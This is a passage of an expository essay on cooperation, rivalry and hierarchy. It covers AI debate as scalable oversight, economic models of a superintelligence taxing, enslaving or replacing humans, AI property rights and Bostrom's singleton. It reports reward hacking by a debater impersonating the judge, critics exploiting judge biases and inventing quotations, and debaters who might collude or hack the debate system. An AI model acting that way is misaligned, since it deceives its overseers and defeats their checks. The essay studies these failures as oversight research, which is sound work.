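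The proof relies on the favourable assumptions that using force consumes no resources, everyone knows who is stronger, and weak agents can't join together. *Pareto efficiency in the jungle*, a later paper, shows that slightly weaker assumptions about preferences and consumption allow other equilibria if a strong agent can take from only one weaker agent at a time. Production creates a larger problem. If the strongest agent controls the inputs, it may have several ways to make everything it wants, and it has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for others. The model also leaves out how the threat of having goods taken affects the incentive to produce them.

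Rubinstein says in his closing comments that he doesn't favour the jungle, and that the model is partly a critique of how economists teach the virtues of markets. Proving that markets are efficient doesn't show that the initial ownership was fair, just as proving that the jungle is efficient doesn't justify the ranking of strength. Pareto efficiency is therefore a poor test for choosing between cooperation and exploitation, since both can be efficient.

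### Reasons for the strong to hold back

The most systematic reply comes from economists who study order without a government. In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI that gives no weight to human welfare and wants zinc that humans own. If humans can punish theft, and would lose less by punishing it than by tolerating it, the AI buys the zinc. Thompson then asks what would still restrain the AI without that protection.

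The presence of rival AIs is one restraint, because people can move to a rival's territory. Suppose the local AI gets 10 by taking everything once but only 2 in each later period, after people have fled. If it takes less, it can get 6 in every period. By the same reasoning as in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the smaller theft pays if the AI's discount factor is at least

(10 − 6)/(10 − 2) = 0.5.

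The condition comes from Thompson, but the numbers are illustrative. The condition also applies when people can't leave, because people who have lost everything produce less. The economist Mancur Olson argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in his subjects' output, and so taxes them instead of plundering them. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient enough to do the same, since it has no natural lifespan.

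But in both cases the AI never trades, because it gets more by stealing in moderation. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, saying the AI would feed and educate its slaves if that increased their output. The argument is a good reply to the prediction that a strong AI would destroy humanity, but it supports the claim that the strong do better by taking.

It also assumes that human output stays valuable. Suppose the AI could replace people with machines that use the same land and energy, and that these machines would earn it nothing in the first period and 8 in every later period. Replacing people would beat taxing them for 6 per period whenever the AI's discount factor was above 0.75, so a patient AI would be a danger to humans. Thompson replies that people could do routine work while the AI used its own processing power for something better. This reply leads back to the original dispute,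 because it accounts for the AI's time but not for the land and energy that people need.

Thompson's last case is an AI with only one chance to take anything. People can refuse to produce more than they need for themselves, which leaves little to steal, and a sufficiently patient AI will then pay in advance for more. The idea comes from Peter Leeson's research on banditry in precolonial west central Africa. This strategy works only if the AI can seize goods but can't force people to work, whereas Thompson's discussion of slavery assumes it can force them. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires an impatient AI that people can neither punish nor escape. Cheap replacements for human labour would also lead to it.

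Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, propose giving AI systems legal rights to own property, make contracts and sue for harm. If people can switch off an AI or confiscate its earnings at will, it gains little from peaceful work and has a reason to attack first. People can anticipate this, which gives them a reason to attack too. If AI systems had these rights, both sides could expect gains from future trade, which they would lose in a conflict.

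With the standard payoffs, giving an AI legal rights turns a single prisoner's dilemma into a repeated one, where peace can last if both sides give enough weight to the future. The proposal has the advantage of not requiring the AI to care about people, but it does require courts that can bind both sides, and people must continue to have something the AI would rather buy than take. Legal rights help humans make a credible promise, but they don't solve the problem of a rising power, because an AI that later outgrew the courts could break its own promises. The property it had accumulated by then could even help it do so, which would make property rights the kind of concession Powell describes.

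A strong party might also hold back because it may later meet a stronger one and want to be known for sparing the weak. Suppose taking the weak side's share would gain it 0.05, and it has a 10 per cent chance of meeting someone who could take the 0.95 it already holds. Restraint is the better choice only if a good record makes that party at least 53 percentage points less likely to take the 0.95 when they meet. That stronger party would have to learn about the record and have some reason to reward it.

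Fear of someone stronger could give an agent a reason to spare weaker ones, but only if nobody is sure of being the strongest. In Piccione and Rubinstein's jungle, everyone knows the ranking. The strongest agent has nobody to fear, so it takes what it likes regardless of what the second strongest has done. The second therefore gains nothing by sparing the third, and the same reasoning applies down the ranking, much as a known last round undermines cooperation in a repeated game.

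## The case for rivalry by design

The arguments for cooperation and exploitation are both based on what the parties themselves gain. The argument for rivalry is that it benefits somebody else. Two shops in a price war may both lose money, but their customers gain. A trial sets two lawyers against each other to help the court find out what happened. AI developers also use rivalry to train systems and check their answers.

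### Why zero-sum games suit learning

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose a thief can open one of two safes, which hold 1 coin and 3 coins, while a guard watches one of them. The thief gets the coins unless the guard is watching the safe she opens. If she always tried the large safe, the guard would always watch it. But if she chooses at random, opening the small safe three times in four and the large one otherwise, she averages 0.75 coins whatever the guard does. The guard can hold her average to 0.75 by watching the large safe three times in four.

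The most the thief can guarantee herself therefore equals the least the guard can hold her to. This is the minimax equality, and it holds in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many moves. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses it to describe competition between two language-model agents.

All equilibria of such a game also have the same value. Suppose the thief averages v in equilibrium A and w in equilibrium B. If the thief from B meets the guard from A, she averages at most v, because no thief does better against that guard, and at least w, because no guard does better against that thief. So w is at most v, and the opposite pairing shows that v is at most w. Players who learned different equilibria can therefore meet for the first time and still get the game's value.

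Some learning rules find this value through play alone. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by making the best single choice in every round, against the same moves by its opponent. Simple "no-regret" rules bring the average regret towards zero, whatever the opponent does. Suppose both players use such rules until neither has an average regret above ε, and the thief has earned u per round. She could not have averaged more than u + ε by picking the same safe every time against the guard's past choices, and the guard could not have held her average below u − ε by repeating one choice against hers. The value of the game must lie between these limits, so either player can secure it to within 2ε by choosing at random in the same proportions as in their past play.

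Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) point out in *AI safety via debate* that self-play also gives each learner an opponent of about its own strength. Beginners play beginners, and when one improves, the other's task gets slightly harder. Self-play had already produced very strong programs for Go and chess. But the no-regret guarantee covers the average of all the strategies played, and the latest strategies may keep cycling. Irving and colleagues knew of no theory that explained why self-play should converge.

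Games with shared interests don't have interchangeable equilibria. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, each player sees everyone's cards except her own, and players can give each other only a limited number of hints about a card's colour or number. Two programs that train together might learn to use "this card is red" to mean "play it", while another pair uses the same hint to mean "throw it away". Each pair can score well, but if they swap partners, a hint to play a card gets it thrown away. If good play required ten independent conventions with two options each, partners trained apart would agree on all ten about once in a thousand times.

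Training with a variety of partners or talking beforehand can reduce this problem. The ease of learning zero-sum games does not make them good for the players. Their payoffs always have the same sum, so no outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. The benefit goes to whoever wanted a strong player or a well-tested answer.

### Debate before a judge

Developers often train AI systems by having people judge their answers, which is difficult when an answer is too complicated for a person to check. Irving and colleagues proposed training two systems to debate each other. Both see a question and give their answers, which may be the same, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A judge reads the debate and decides which system gave the most true and useful information. That system wins, the other loses, and both learn from the result. After training, users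 can ask for an answer without a debate.

Suppose Alice claims that there are 169 prime numbers below 1,000, when there are 168. She must also say how many are below 500. If she correctly says 95, she is claiming 74 in the upper half. There are 73, so Bob points to that half. After about ten halvings they reach a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. A hundred halvings would be enough for a range of more than 10³⁰ numbers.

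This example is part of a general result in complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require. A judge working alone can answer only the questions it can work out in a reasonable time. An adviser lets it settle questions whose answers come with evidence that it can check, roughly the class called NP. An opponent who can reply adds questions about whether Alice has a statement that survives every reply, and further rounds add further layers. With ∃ for "there is" and ∀ for "for every", Alice is right if

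∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …),

where q is the question, the x's are the debaters' statements in turn, and H is the judge's verdict that Alice has won. If the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question (as a polynomial), perfect play can answer any question in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Computer scientists believe, but haven't proved, that PSPACE is larger than NP, so in theory an opponent lets a judge answer more than a single adviser does.

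The theorem assumes perfect play and a judge that reliably checks the final step, and Irving and colleagues present it only as an analogy. For real debates they rely on the empirical claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Their experiment used images of handwritten digits. Two programs, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, saw the whole image and took turns revealing pixels, six in total, to a third program that acted as judge. The judge had recognised 59.4 per cent of digits from six random pixels, and it sided with the honest program in 88.9 per cent of debates. That fell to 74.4 per cent when the liar didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, so much of the honest program's advantage came from holding the liar to one answer.

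An honest debater may also know that a long argument is wrong without being able to find the faulty step. Theorists call this the obfuscated-arguments problem. One answer is prover–estimator debate, in which one system breaks its claim into smaller ones and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), this method's guarantees hold only on average and for a weaker kind of equilibrium than earlier protocols used.

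*AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) gives the claim about lying some indirect support, since language models argued more persuasively for views they already held. But a debater that believes a falsehood may get the same advantage from its sincerity, and defend the falsehood as well as its opponent defends the truth.

### Debate compared with a single adviser

Most experiments compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. An early test, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Debate beat consultancy when people argued, but not when language models did.

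*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports better results from models in a similar test. Two copies of a model read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and a program marked the genuine quotations for the judge. Without help, model judges chose the right answer 48 per cent of the time, and people 60 per cent. The researchers then made the models more persuasive by generating many arguments and keeping the most convincing, which raised the judges' accuracy in debates but lowered it when they had a single adviser.

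Later experiments gave debaters no hidden text. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) asked people about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) asked about unfamiliar science and technology, and was designed so that about half of the judges started with a mistaken view of the topic.

| Experiment | Who argued, who judged | Accuracy with debate | Accuracy with a single adviser |
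|---|---|---|---|
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | People, people | 84% | 74% |
| *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* | Models, people | 78% | 80% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models, models | 76% | 54% |
| Khan and colleagues | Models, people | 88% | 78% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* | Models, people | 70.1% (63.2% before) | 60.0% (61.4% before) |
| Carro and colleagues | Models, people | 57.6% (41.3% before) | 48.8% (51.3% before) |

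Debate usually helps judges more than a single adviser does, but the figures overstate its advantage. In experiments by Khan and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues, the single adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always believed it would be right only half the time. Real advisers may be right much more often. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but it left them only about 8 points more accurate than a coin toss. When weaker language models did the judging, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 from 85 to 90 per cent but seemed to lower that of Claude Sonnet 4 from 85 to 79, a drop that could be chance.

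The comparison changes when the adviser chooses which answer to argue for. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), judges with such an adviser were often at least as accurate overall as judges of a debate. But when the chosen answer was wrong, judges were much more likely to notice in a debate.

Whether debate works better than a single adviser can therefore depend on how often the adviser is right. Suppose a judge with one adviser accepts 95 per cent of right answers but rejects only 20 per cent of wrong ones, while in a debate the judge accepts 85 per cent of right answers and rejects 60 per cent of wrong ones. If the adviser is right nine times in ten, the judge is correct 87.5 per cent of the time with the adviser alone and 82.5 per cent with debate. If the adviser is right only seven times in ten, the judge is correct 72.5 per cent of the time with the adviser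 alone and 77.5 per cent with debate. With these invented figures, debate is better whenever the adviser is wrong more than a fifth of the time, or when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a judge. One model solved a programming or logic problem, another criticised the solution, and a weaker model judged it. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points with three of five pairs of models, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions. It made no measurable difference with the other two. Where the critic helped, it was better than the judge at recognising mistakes, and the judge checked the criticism instead of just summarising it. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

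Further rounds of rebuttal brought no measurable improvement, and the critic was free to agree with the solution. The improvement therefore came mostly from a competent second opinion, and it is little evidence of whether the two parties need opposed interests.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) challenge debate more directly in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They told two models that disagreed on an expert-level question to find exactly where they disagreed, and let either one change its answer. A weaker judge reached 62.1 per cent accuracy with this method, compared with 49.2 per cent with a debate in which each model had to defend its original answer.

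The gain comes from cases the advisers settle themselves. Suppose they agree on the right answer half the time, agree on a wrong one a fifth of the time, and otherwise leave the decision to a judge who is right 55 per cent of the time. If the judge accepts whatever they agree on, the final answer is right about 67 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.3 × 0.55), compared with 55 per cent if they never agree. But if they agree on a wrong answer half the time and on the right one only a fifth of the time, accuracy falls to about 37 per cent. Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers follow instructions and reason reliably, and they think both methods are vulnerable to a dishonest adviser. Cooperation is therefore the better choice for a judge who already has good reason to trust the advisers, while debate was meant for judges who lack that reason.

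### Training against a critic

These experiments mostly tested finished models, but the original proposal was to train models through debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) did this with mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One version rewarded a model, called Alice, whenever a weaker model accepted its solution. The other added a critic, Bob, whose reward was 1 minus Alice's. The same model played both parts. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

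Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, a problem known as reward hacking. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90 per cent of her solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic. Her rewards rose while her accuracy fell. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 without him and 77.3 when the researchers trained her directly on the correct answers. Her accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters more than the two extra points because a developer without an answer key can't tell when a model has passed its peak. Kenton and colleagues saw no clear sign of the cycles that had worried Irving and colleagues.

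But rivalry also gave Bob a reason to fool the judge. In early trials he wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting him to 150 words solved this but left him less room to explain a subtle error. Telling Bob to confirm correct solutions made no difference by the end of training, since he earned nothing by conceding. He invented quotations when facing a deliberately weakened judge, and letting Alice reply restored some of the lost accuracy. Kenton and colleagues think that without such restrictions, trained debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge. They tested only mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and persuasion may be harder to tell from good reasoning in other subjects.

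People are also open to manipulation. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used rhetoric that added no evidence but was designed to exploit common biases. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average. The right and wrong sides used the rhetoric equally often, so the result shows that skill at persuasion can win some debates regardless of the truth, not that debate favours liars. That is still a problem if liars have more use for the skill. Even a correct verdict doesn't fully protect the judge, because a debater can choose and frame true statements to influence what else the judge believes, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out.

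### What rivals gain by a truce

Rivalry can also use up much of the prize. Suppose Row and Column compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of their total spending. If Row spends x and Column spends y, Row expects a net gain of 100x/(x + y) − x. At Row's best choice, one more unit of spending adds one unit to its expected winnings, so 100y/(x + y)² = 1. Column is in the same position, so each spends 25 and expects a net gain of 25, when they could have split the prize and had 50 each. With ten rivals, each would spend 9, and together they would use up 90 of the 100.

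Whether that money is wasted depends on what it buys. A judge may learn from both sides' arguments, just as customers benefit from better products. But if two advertising campaigns cancel each other out, the rivals lose 50 and nobody else gains it.

The same loss gives the rivals a reason to stop competing. If Row and Column agree to spend nothing and split the prize, each gets 50, but if one secretly spends a little, it wins nearly 100. This is a prisoner's dilemma with a temptation of about 100, a reward of 50 and a punishment of 25. By the earlier formula, a truce in the repeated game holds if the discount factor is at least (100 − 50)/(100 − 25), or two-thirds. Sellers who fix prices rely on the same logic. When rivals stop competing, the outsider who was meant to benefit loses whatever the competition provided.

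Rivals in a strictly zero-sum game can't both gain from such a deal, because their total payoff is fixed, even if the game is repeated. This is why Irving and colleagues warn against making debate friendlier. If the judge rewarded both debaters for seeming honest, they could agree on a consistent set of lies. But a debate designed to be zero-sum may not be so in practice. Arguing may take effort that both debaters would rather save, or they may want something outside the debate that they could get by working together. Developers usually use two copies of one model so that the debaters are equally strong, but whatever inclines one copy to hold back may then incline the other to do the same.

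Irving and colleagues consider an extreme case in which Alice tries to break into the computer system that runs the debate and change the rules so that both sides always win. They answer that Bob could win by exposing her. This possibility protects the judge only if Bob would rather win that one debate than share in every later victory.

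## The case for central direction

People who all want the same thing can still fail to get it if each knows only part of the situation. A planner who knows what everyone knows could tell each of them what to do. The case for central direction therefore applies even without the opposed interests that debates and price wars need.

### What a planner can copy

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000) give the example of two robots pushing a box together, where talking would take time away from pushing. Suppose one of two doors is open, each equally likely, and only Robot A can see which. The box moves only if both robots push the same way. If they can't communicate, Robot B has to guess, so the best plan works half the time. A planner who sees through A's camera and steers both robots succeeds every time.

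The same reasoning applies to any team. The peers' plan assigns each member an action for everything that member might observe. A planner who receives all the observations can carry out the same plan by basing each member's action only on what that member would have known. She can therefore use any plan the peers could, as well as plans that combine their observations. If she shares their goal, and communication and computation take no time or resources, she can't do worse than they would.

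But under those conditions the peers also do at least as well as the planner. Robot A can tell Robot B which door is open. If peers share every observation and have agreed how to choose between equally good plans, each can work out what the planner would have ordered and do their part. Central direction can beat a team of equals with a common goal only when communicating, computing or reaching agreement takes time or other resources.

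### Planning for separate agents

Bernstein, Givan and colleagues (2002), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, worked out how much computation such planning requires. In their model, all the agents share one reward, and the world changes at each step, partly by chance and partly because of the agents' actions. The problem is to determine whether any plan achieves a given average reward when there are fewer steps than possible states of the world.

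| Who acts | What they observe | Difficulty | What this means |
|---|---|---|---|
| One controller | Everything | P-complete | The time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size |
| One controller | Part of the situation | PSPACE-complete | A moderate amount of memory is enough, but there is probably no fast method |
| Two or more agents | Each has its own partial view | NEXP-complete | There is certainly no fast method, and the time needed probably grows faster than exponentially |

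"Complete" means that a problem is among the hardest in its class. NEXP is the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time.

The difficulty appears even in small cases. Suppose two agents act for five steps, each choosing between two actions at every step and making one of two observations between steps. Each agent has 31 possible observation histories, including the empty one at the start, and its plan must specify an action for each. That gives about two billion plans per agent and 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of plans. A controller who received both agents' observations could face about 70,000 histories of observations and actions, but could consider them one at a time, working backwards from the last step and choosing the best of four pairs of actions for each. Separate agents can't do this, because one agent's best action depends on what the other will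 do, which depends on what the other has seen. Better methods don't need to list every pair of plans, but no method can solve every problem of this kind in polynomial time.

The proof turns a known tiling puzzle into a task for two agents. Each agent learns the position of one square on a board and names a tile for it. They lose points if they name different tiles for the same square, or tiles that don't fit together for neighbouring squares. Neither knows which square the other has, so they can be sure of losing no points only if both follow the same correct tiling of the whole board. The board's size can be written in a few digits even when it has more squares than any computer could list.

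The problem is this hard even if the agents' observations together reveal everything, so the difficulty can come entirely from how the information is spread. But putting someone in charge doesn't solve it, because in this model a central planner already writes the plans and the agents carry them out without reporting back. The problem becomes easier if the agents pool their observations as they go, but peers can do that too. Many actual jobs are much easier than the worst case, although Bernstein and colleagues note that the approximate methods then available could at best find a plan that no small change would improve.

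### Links and bottlenecks

Pooling information takes fewer links if everyone reports to one person. Ten peers who all report to each other need 45 links, while a manager with nine workers needs 9. For a hundred people, the numbers are 4,950 and 99. If each of ten peers sends the other nine a report that takes a minute to read, the team spends 90 minutes reading. If nine workers each send such a report to a manager and get back an order that takes a minute to read, the total is 18 minutes.

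The managed team saves effort but takes a minute longer. The peers all read at the same time and finish in nine minutes, whereas the manager spends nine minutes reading reports and the workers then spend a minute reading their orders. She can also become a bottleneck. If each worker brings her one six-minute question an hour, nine workers take up 54 minutes of every hour. Eleven would need 66, and the queue would grow all day. Supervisors could relieve her, but reports would then pass through more people. If each handover loses 5 per cent of the important details, four handovers lose about 19 per cent.

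The manager is also a single point of failure. If she leaves, the team loses all nine links, while a team of ten peers that loses one member still has 36. In *Can Lessons From Human Teams Be Applied to Multi-Agent Systems?* (2025), flat teams of language-model agents averaged 5.26 points more than hierarchical ones, which bottlenecks may also explain. However, *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) found that flat teams wrote clearer and more useful texts but were not more accurate.

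### Knowledge that stays local

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek, writing about whole economies, denied that a planner could ever have everyone's information. He argued that almost everyone has some useful knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place" that others lack. A central authority has to work from statistics, which lump together things that differ in location or quality, though those differences may matter for a particular decision.

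Suppose ten bakeries each sell 80 loaves on some days and 120 on others, and only the baker can tell in the morning which it will be. A planner who knows only the average sends each bakery 100 loaves, so every bakery has 20 too many or too few. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make such decisions, learning what they need to know about the wider economy mainly from prices.

This objection is strong against a planner who decides every detail, but weaker against a manager who lets the bakers order their own bread and decides only where to open the next shop. How much knowledge stays local also depends on technology, since bakers with telephones could report their needs every morning. But they might not report them truthfully. If the planner pays for unsold bread, a baker who never wants to run out will ask for 120 loaves every day. The dominance argument assumes a common goal,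 and without one the planner may not get the information she needs even when it is easy to send.

### Why firms exist

Many people work under orders, even though prices can also coordinate their work. In *The Nature of the Firm*, the economist Ronald Coase (1937) observed that a worker who moves from one department to another does so because his employer tells him to, not because a price has changed. Coase's explanation was that using prices is costly, because people have to find out what the relevant prices are and then negotiate a contract for each exchange. In a firm, each worker makes a single contract with the employer instead of a series with everyone he works with. He agrees to follow instructions within certain limits in return for pay, so nobody has to specify every task in advance.

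This raises the opposite question of why one big firm doesn't produce everything. Coase answered that as a firm grows, organising each extra transaction tends to cost more, and its managers make more mistakes about where to use resources. A firm therefore expands until handling one more transaction internally costs as much as buying from outside.

Suppose a market deal costs 20 to arrange and organising the nth task inside a firm costs n. The firm does 20 tasks itself and buys the rest. If the telephone halves the cost of organising, the firm grows to 40 tasks, but if it also halves the cost of market deals, the firm stays at 20. Coase made the same point about inventions in general, which can shrink firms if they lower the cost of market deals more than the cost of organising.

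Oliver Williamson tried to predict which transactions belong inside a firm. His Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (Williamson, 2009), starts from the limits of human foresight, which leave every complex contract incomplete. When something unexpected happens and a lot is at stake, one side may abandon the spirit of the agreement. This does little harm if both sides can easily find other partners. But if they have made investments that are useful only in dealing with each other, the case for putting both under one management grows stronger.

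Suppose a supplier would have to spend 60 on a machine that is useful to only one buyer. The parts would then cost another 20 to make and be worth 100 to the buyer, for a total gain of 20. But once the supplier has bought the machine, the buyer can reopen negotiations. The 60 is already spent, so the two are now dividing 80, the value of the parts minus the 20 it takes to make them. An equal split gives the supplier 40, which doesn't cover the machine, so a supplier who foresees this won't buy it. A firm that owned both businesses would buy the machine and gain 20. As in Fearon's account of preventive war, both sides lose because one can't make a binding promise.

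Williamson acknowledges that appeals to transaction costs earned a bad reputation because people could use them to explain anything after the fact. A cost matters only if it differs between the arrangements being compared. Joint ownership, for instance, doesn't end all haggling, because two departments may fight over a budget as bitterly as two companies over a price.

Firms are an awkward example of hierarchy as an alternative to cooperation, because their hierarchy is itself a cooperative bargain about who will give the orders. Employer and worker both agree to it, and either can return to the market if it stops benefiting them.

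### Hierarchy in human teams

The largest body of evidence on whether hierarchy helps teams comes from workplace psychology, and it is mildly unfavourable. *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness* (Greer, de Jong and colleagues, 2018) combined 54 studies covering 13,914 teams. The correlation between hierarchy and performance was −0.08, which accounts for less than 1 per cent of the variation in performance. If hierarchy and performance both follow bell curves, the more hierarchical of two randomly chosen teams would perform worse about 52.5 per cent of the time. The correlation between hierarchy and viability, meaning a team's capacity to keep working together, was −0.11.

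Conflict accounted for the harm. The correlation was more negative when members differed in their skills and when the ranking could change. Greer and colleagues originally reported the same for teams with changing membership, but a correction to their data removed that result. They found no support for the predictions that hierarchy improves performance through better coordination, or that it helps more when tasks are complex or members depend heavily on one another. Hierarchy did help more when tasks were ambiguous.

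Later research also points to conflict. Luo, Furuoka and Zuo (2025), in *Why and how power disparity harm team performance*, surveyed 62 teams in Chinese companies. Unequal power went with more personal conflict, which lowered performance, but also with more disagreement about the work, which raised it. The harm was larger than the benefit, though the harm was smaller where members agreed on who ranked where. Jensen, Cheng and Benson (2026), in *Is Hierarchy Good or Bad for Teams?*, followed more than 300 teams and found that the most functional had only small differences in both dominance and prestige. *A Meta-Analysis of Different Forms of Shared Leadership-Team Performance Relations* used data on 3,198 teams and found that teams that shared leadership performed better. Such correlations don't establish causation, because a team that is doing well may find it easier to share leadership.

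"Hierarchy" also has several meanings in this research. *Not Just Large* (2026) distinguishes the concentration of power or status in a few people, the size of the differences among all members, and one-way chains of influence. The last is closest to a chain of command. *Different views of hierarchy and why they matter* (Bunderson, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2016) contrasts such chains with inequality, and it is the only study of them left in the corrected meta-analysis. The figure of −0.08 is therefore mainly evidence about unequal power or status. It doesn't compare managed teams with leaderless ones or test the dominance argument, which assumes that nobody is competing for rank.

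### Whose plan it is

A planner who can carry out any plan may not choose the one her subordinates would prefer. With the standard payoffs, a planner who wants the highest joint welfare orders both prisoners to keep silent, and each gets 3. A planner who cares only about Row orders Row to confess and Column to keep silent, which gives Row 5 and Column nothing. If the payoffs are in money, a planner who wants to enrich herself can order both to keep silent, collect the 6, give each player 1.1 and keep 3.8. The players still get more than their baseline of 1, but only because they could refuse any worse offer.

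The extreme case is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a singleton, in which nobody has anywhere else to go. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine. It could even be a moral code that everyone follows and enforces, which would be closer to cooperation than to command. A singleton could prevent arms races. It could also prevent a race to colonise space in which the competitors burn up the resources everyone wanted, as Carlsmith's "locusts" would. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form.

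His main worry is that a bad singleton would ruin a whole civilisation at once. Suppose ten equally large countries each have an independent 10 per cent chance of turning bad, and a singleton has the same chance. On average, a tenth of humanity ends up badly governed either way. But people in a bad country can emigrate to its neighbours or copy their institutions, and the neighbours may overtake the bad country or intervene in it. If this rescues half of the bad countries, the expected share of people living under bad rule falls to 5 per cent, while under a singleton it stays at 10. The singleton would then be preferable only if rivalry among the countries had more than about a 5 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe as bad as universal misrule.

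A good singleton could preserve different societies within itself to reduce this danger. But Bostrom also thinks surveillance and mind control could let a singleton suppress every internal challenge and last forever, and a bad singleton could use them too.

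## Can self-interested learners reach cooperation?

The folk theorem leaves open whether patient, selfish players will end up cooperating or defecting. Researchers can test this by rewarding each reinforcement learner only for its own payoff and watching what it learns. Independent learners typically learn to defect. Attempts to change this mostly alter who the learners play against or how they learn.

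### Why independent learners defect

Several of the main experiments use a simple prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 2. Each player therefore gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator loses 1 and the defector gets 2.

*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) studies learners that respond only to their partner's last move. Each cooperates with probability p after its partner cooperated and with probability q after its partner defected. The difference, r = p − q, measures how strongly the player reciprocates. It is 1 for tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and 0 for a player who always cooperates or always defects.

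Suppose Row starts cooperating more often. Each extra cooperative move costs Row 1 and leads Column to cooperate r more times on average, where r is Column's reciprocity. Those moves are worth 2r to Row. In general, if cooperating costs c and gives the other player b, cooperating more pays only if

r > c/b,

which is ½ here. If Column's p and q are random numbers between 0 and 1, r exceeds ½ only one time in eight. Row therefore usually learns to cooperate less, and Column does the same for the same reason. Once both always defect, r is zero on each side and any extra cooperation is a pure loss.

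Every step in this decline would raise the learner's payoff if the other player stayed the same. But the other player is learning too, and neither accounts for how it affects what the other learns.

More complex learners also often end up defecting. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) paired two copies of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, in a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. After training, the pair's combined payoff was 2 a round, the amount mutual defection gives, compared with 6 for mutual cooperation.

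Some self-interested learners do cooperate. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes research on Q-learners, which keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Pairs of Q-learners cooperated when they gave weight to both past experience and future rewards. Pairs that remembered past results but gave little weight to future rewards cooperated some of the time, while pairs that quickly discarded past results could end up always defecting.

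However, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that two Q-learners can keep cooperating mostly because they rarely try anything else. This can happen even in a one-shot game, where defecting always has the higher payoff, if both start with optimistic estimates and choose at random less than a fraction 1 − √(c/b) of the time. With the payoffs above, the limit is 29 per cent, and cooperation disappears if they explore more than that. Researchers who report cooperation therefore need to show that the learners tried defecting often enough to learn its payoff.

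### Dilemmas that take many moves

In these games, cooperating is a single labelled move, but elsewhere it is usually a pattern of behaviour that an agent has to learn. Joel Leibo and colleagues studied this kind of cooperation in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017). In one of their games, Wolfpack, two learners play wolves that chase a third player, the prey. When either wolf catches the prey, every wolf within a set distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. A lone wolf can catch the prey but risks losing the carcass to scavengers.

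The wolves became more or less cooperative depending on the size of the capture area and the bonus for hunting together. The researchers then calculated how strategies learned under generous settings did against strategies learned under harsh ones. Some of the resulting payoff tables were prisoner's dilemmas. Others were stag hunts, in which cooperating is the best reply to a cooperator, or games of chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome for both. A small change in the environment can therefore turn one dilemma into another, and a method that solves the prisoner's dilemma may not suit the new one.

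### Anticipating what the other will learn

Jakob Foerster and colleagues proposed a direct remedy in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), a method known as LOLA. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that determine Row's and Column's strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their expected payoffs. An independent learner changes θ₁ to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA learner changes θ₁ to raise

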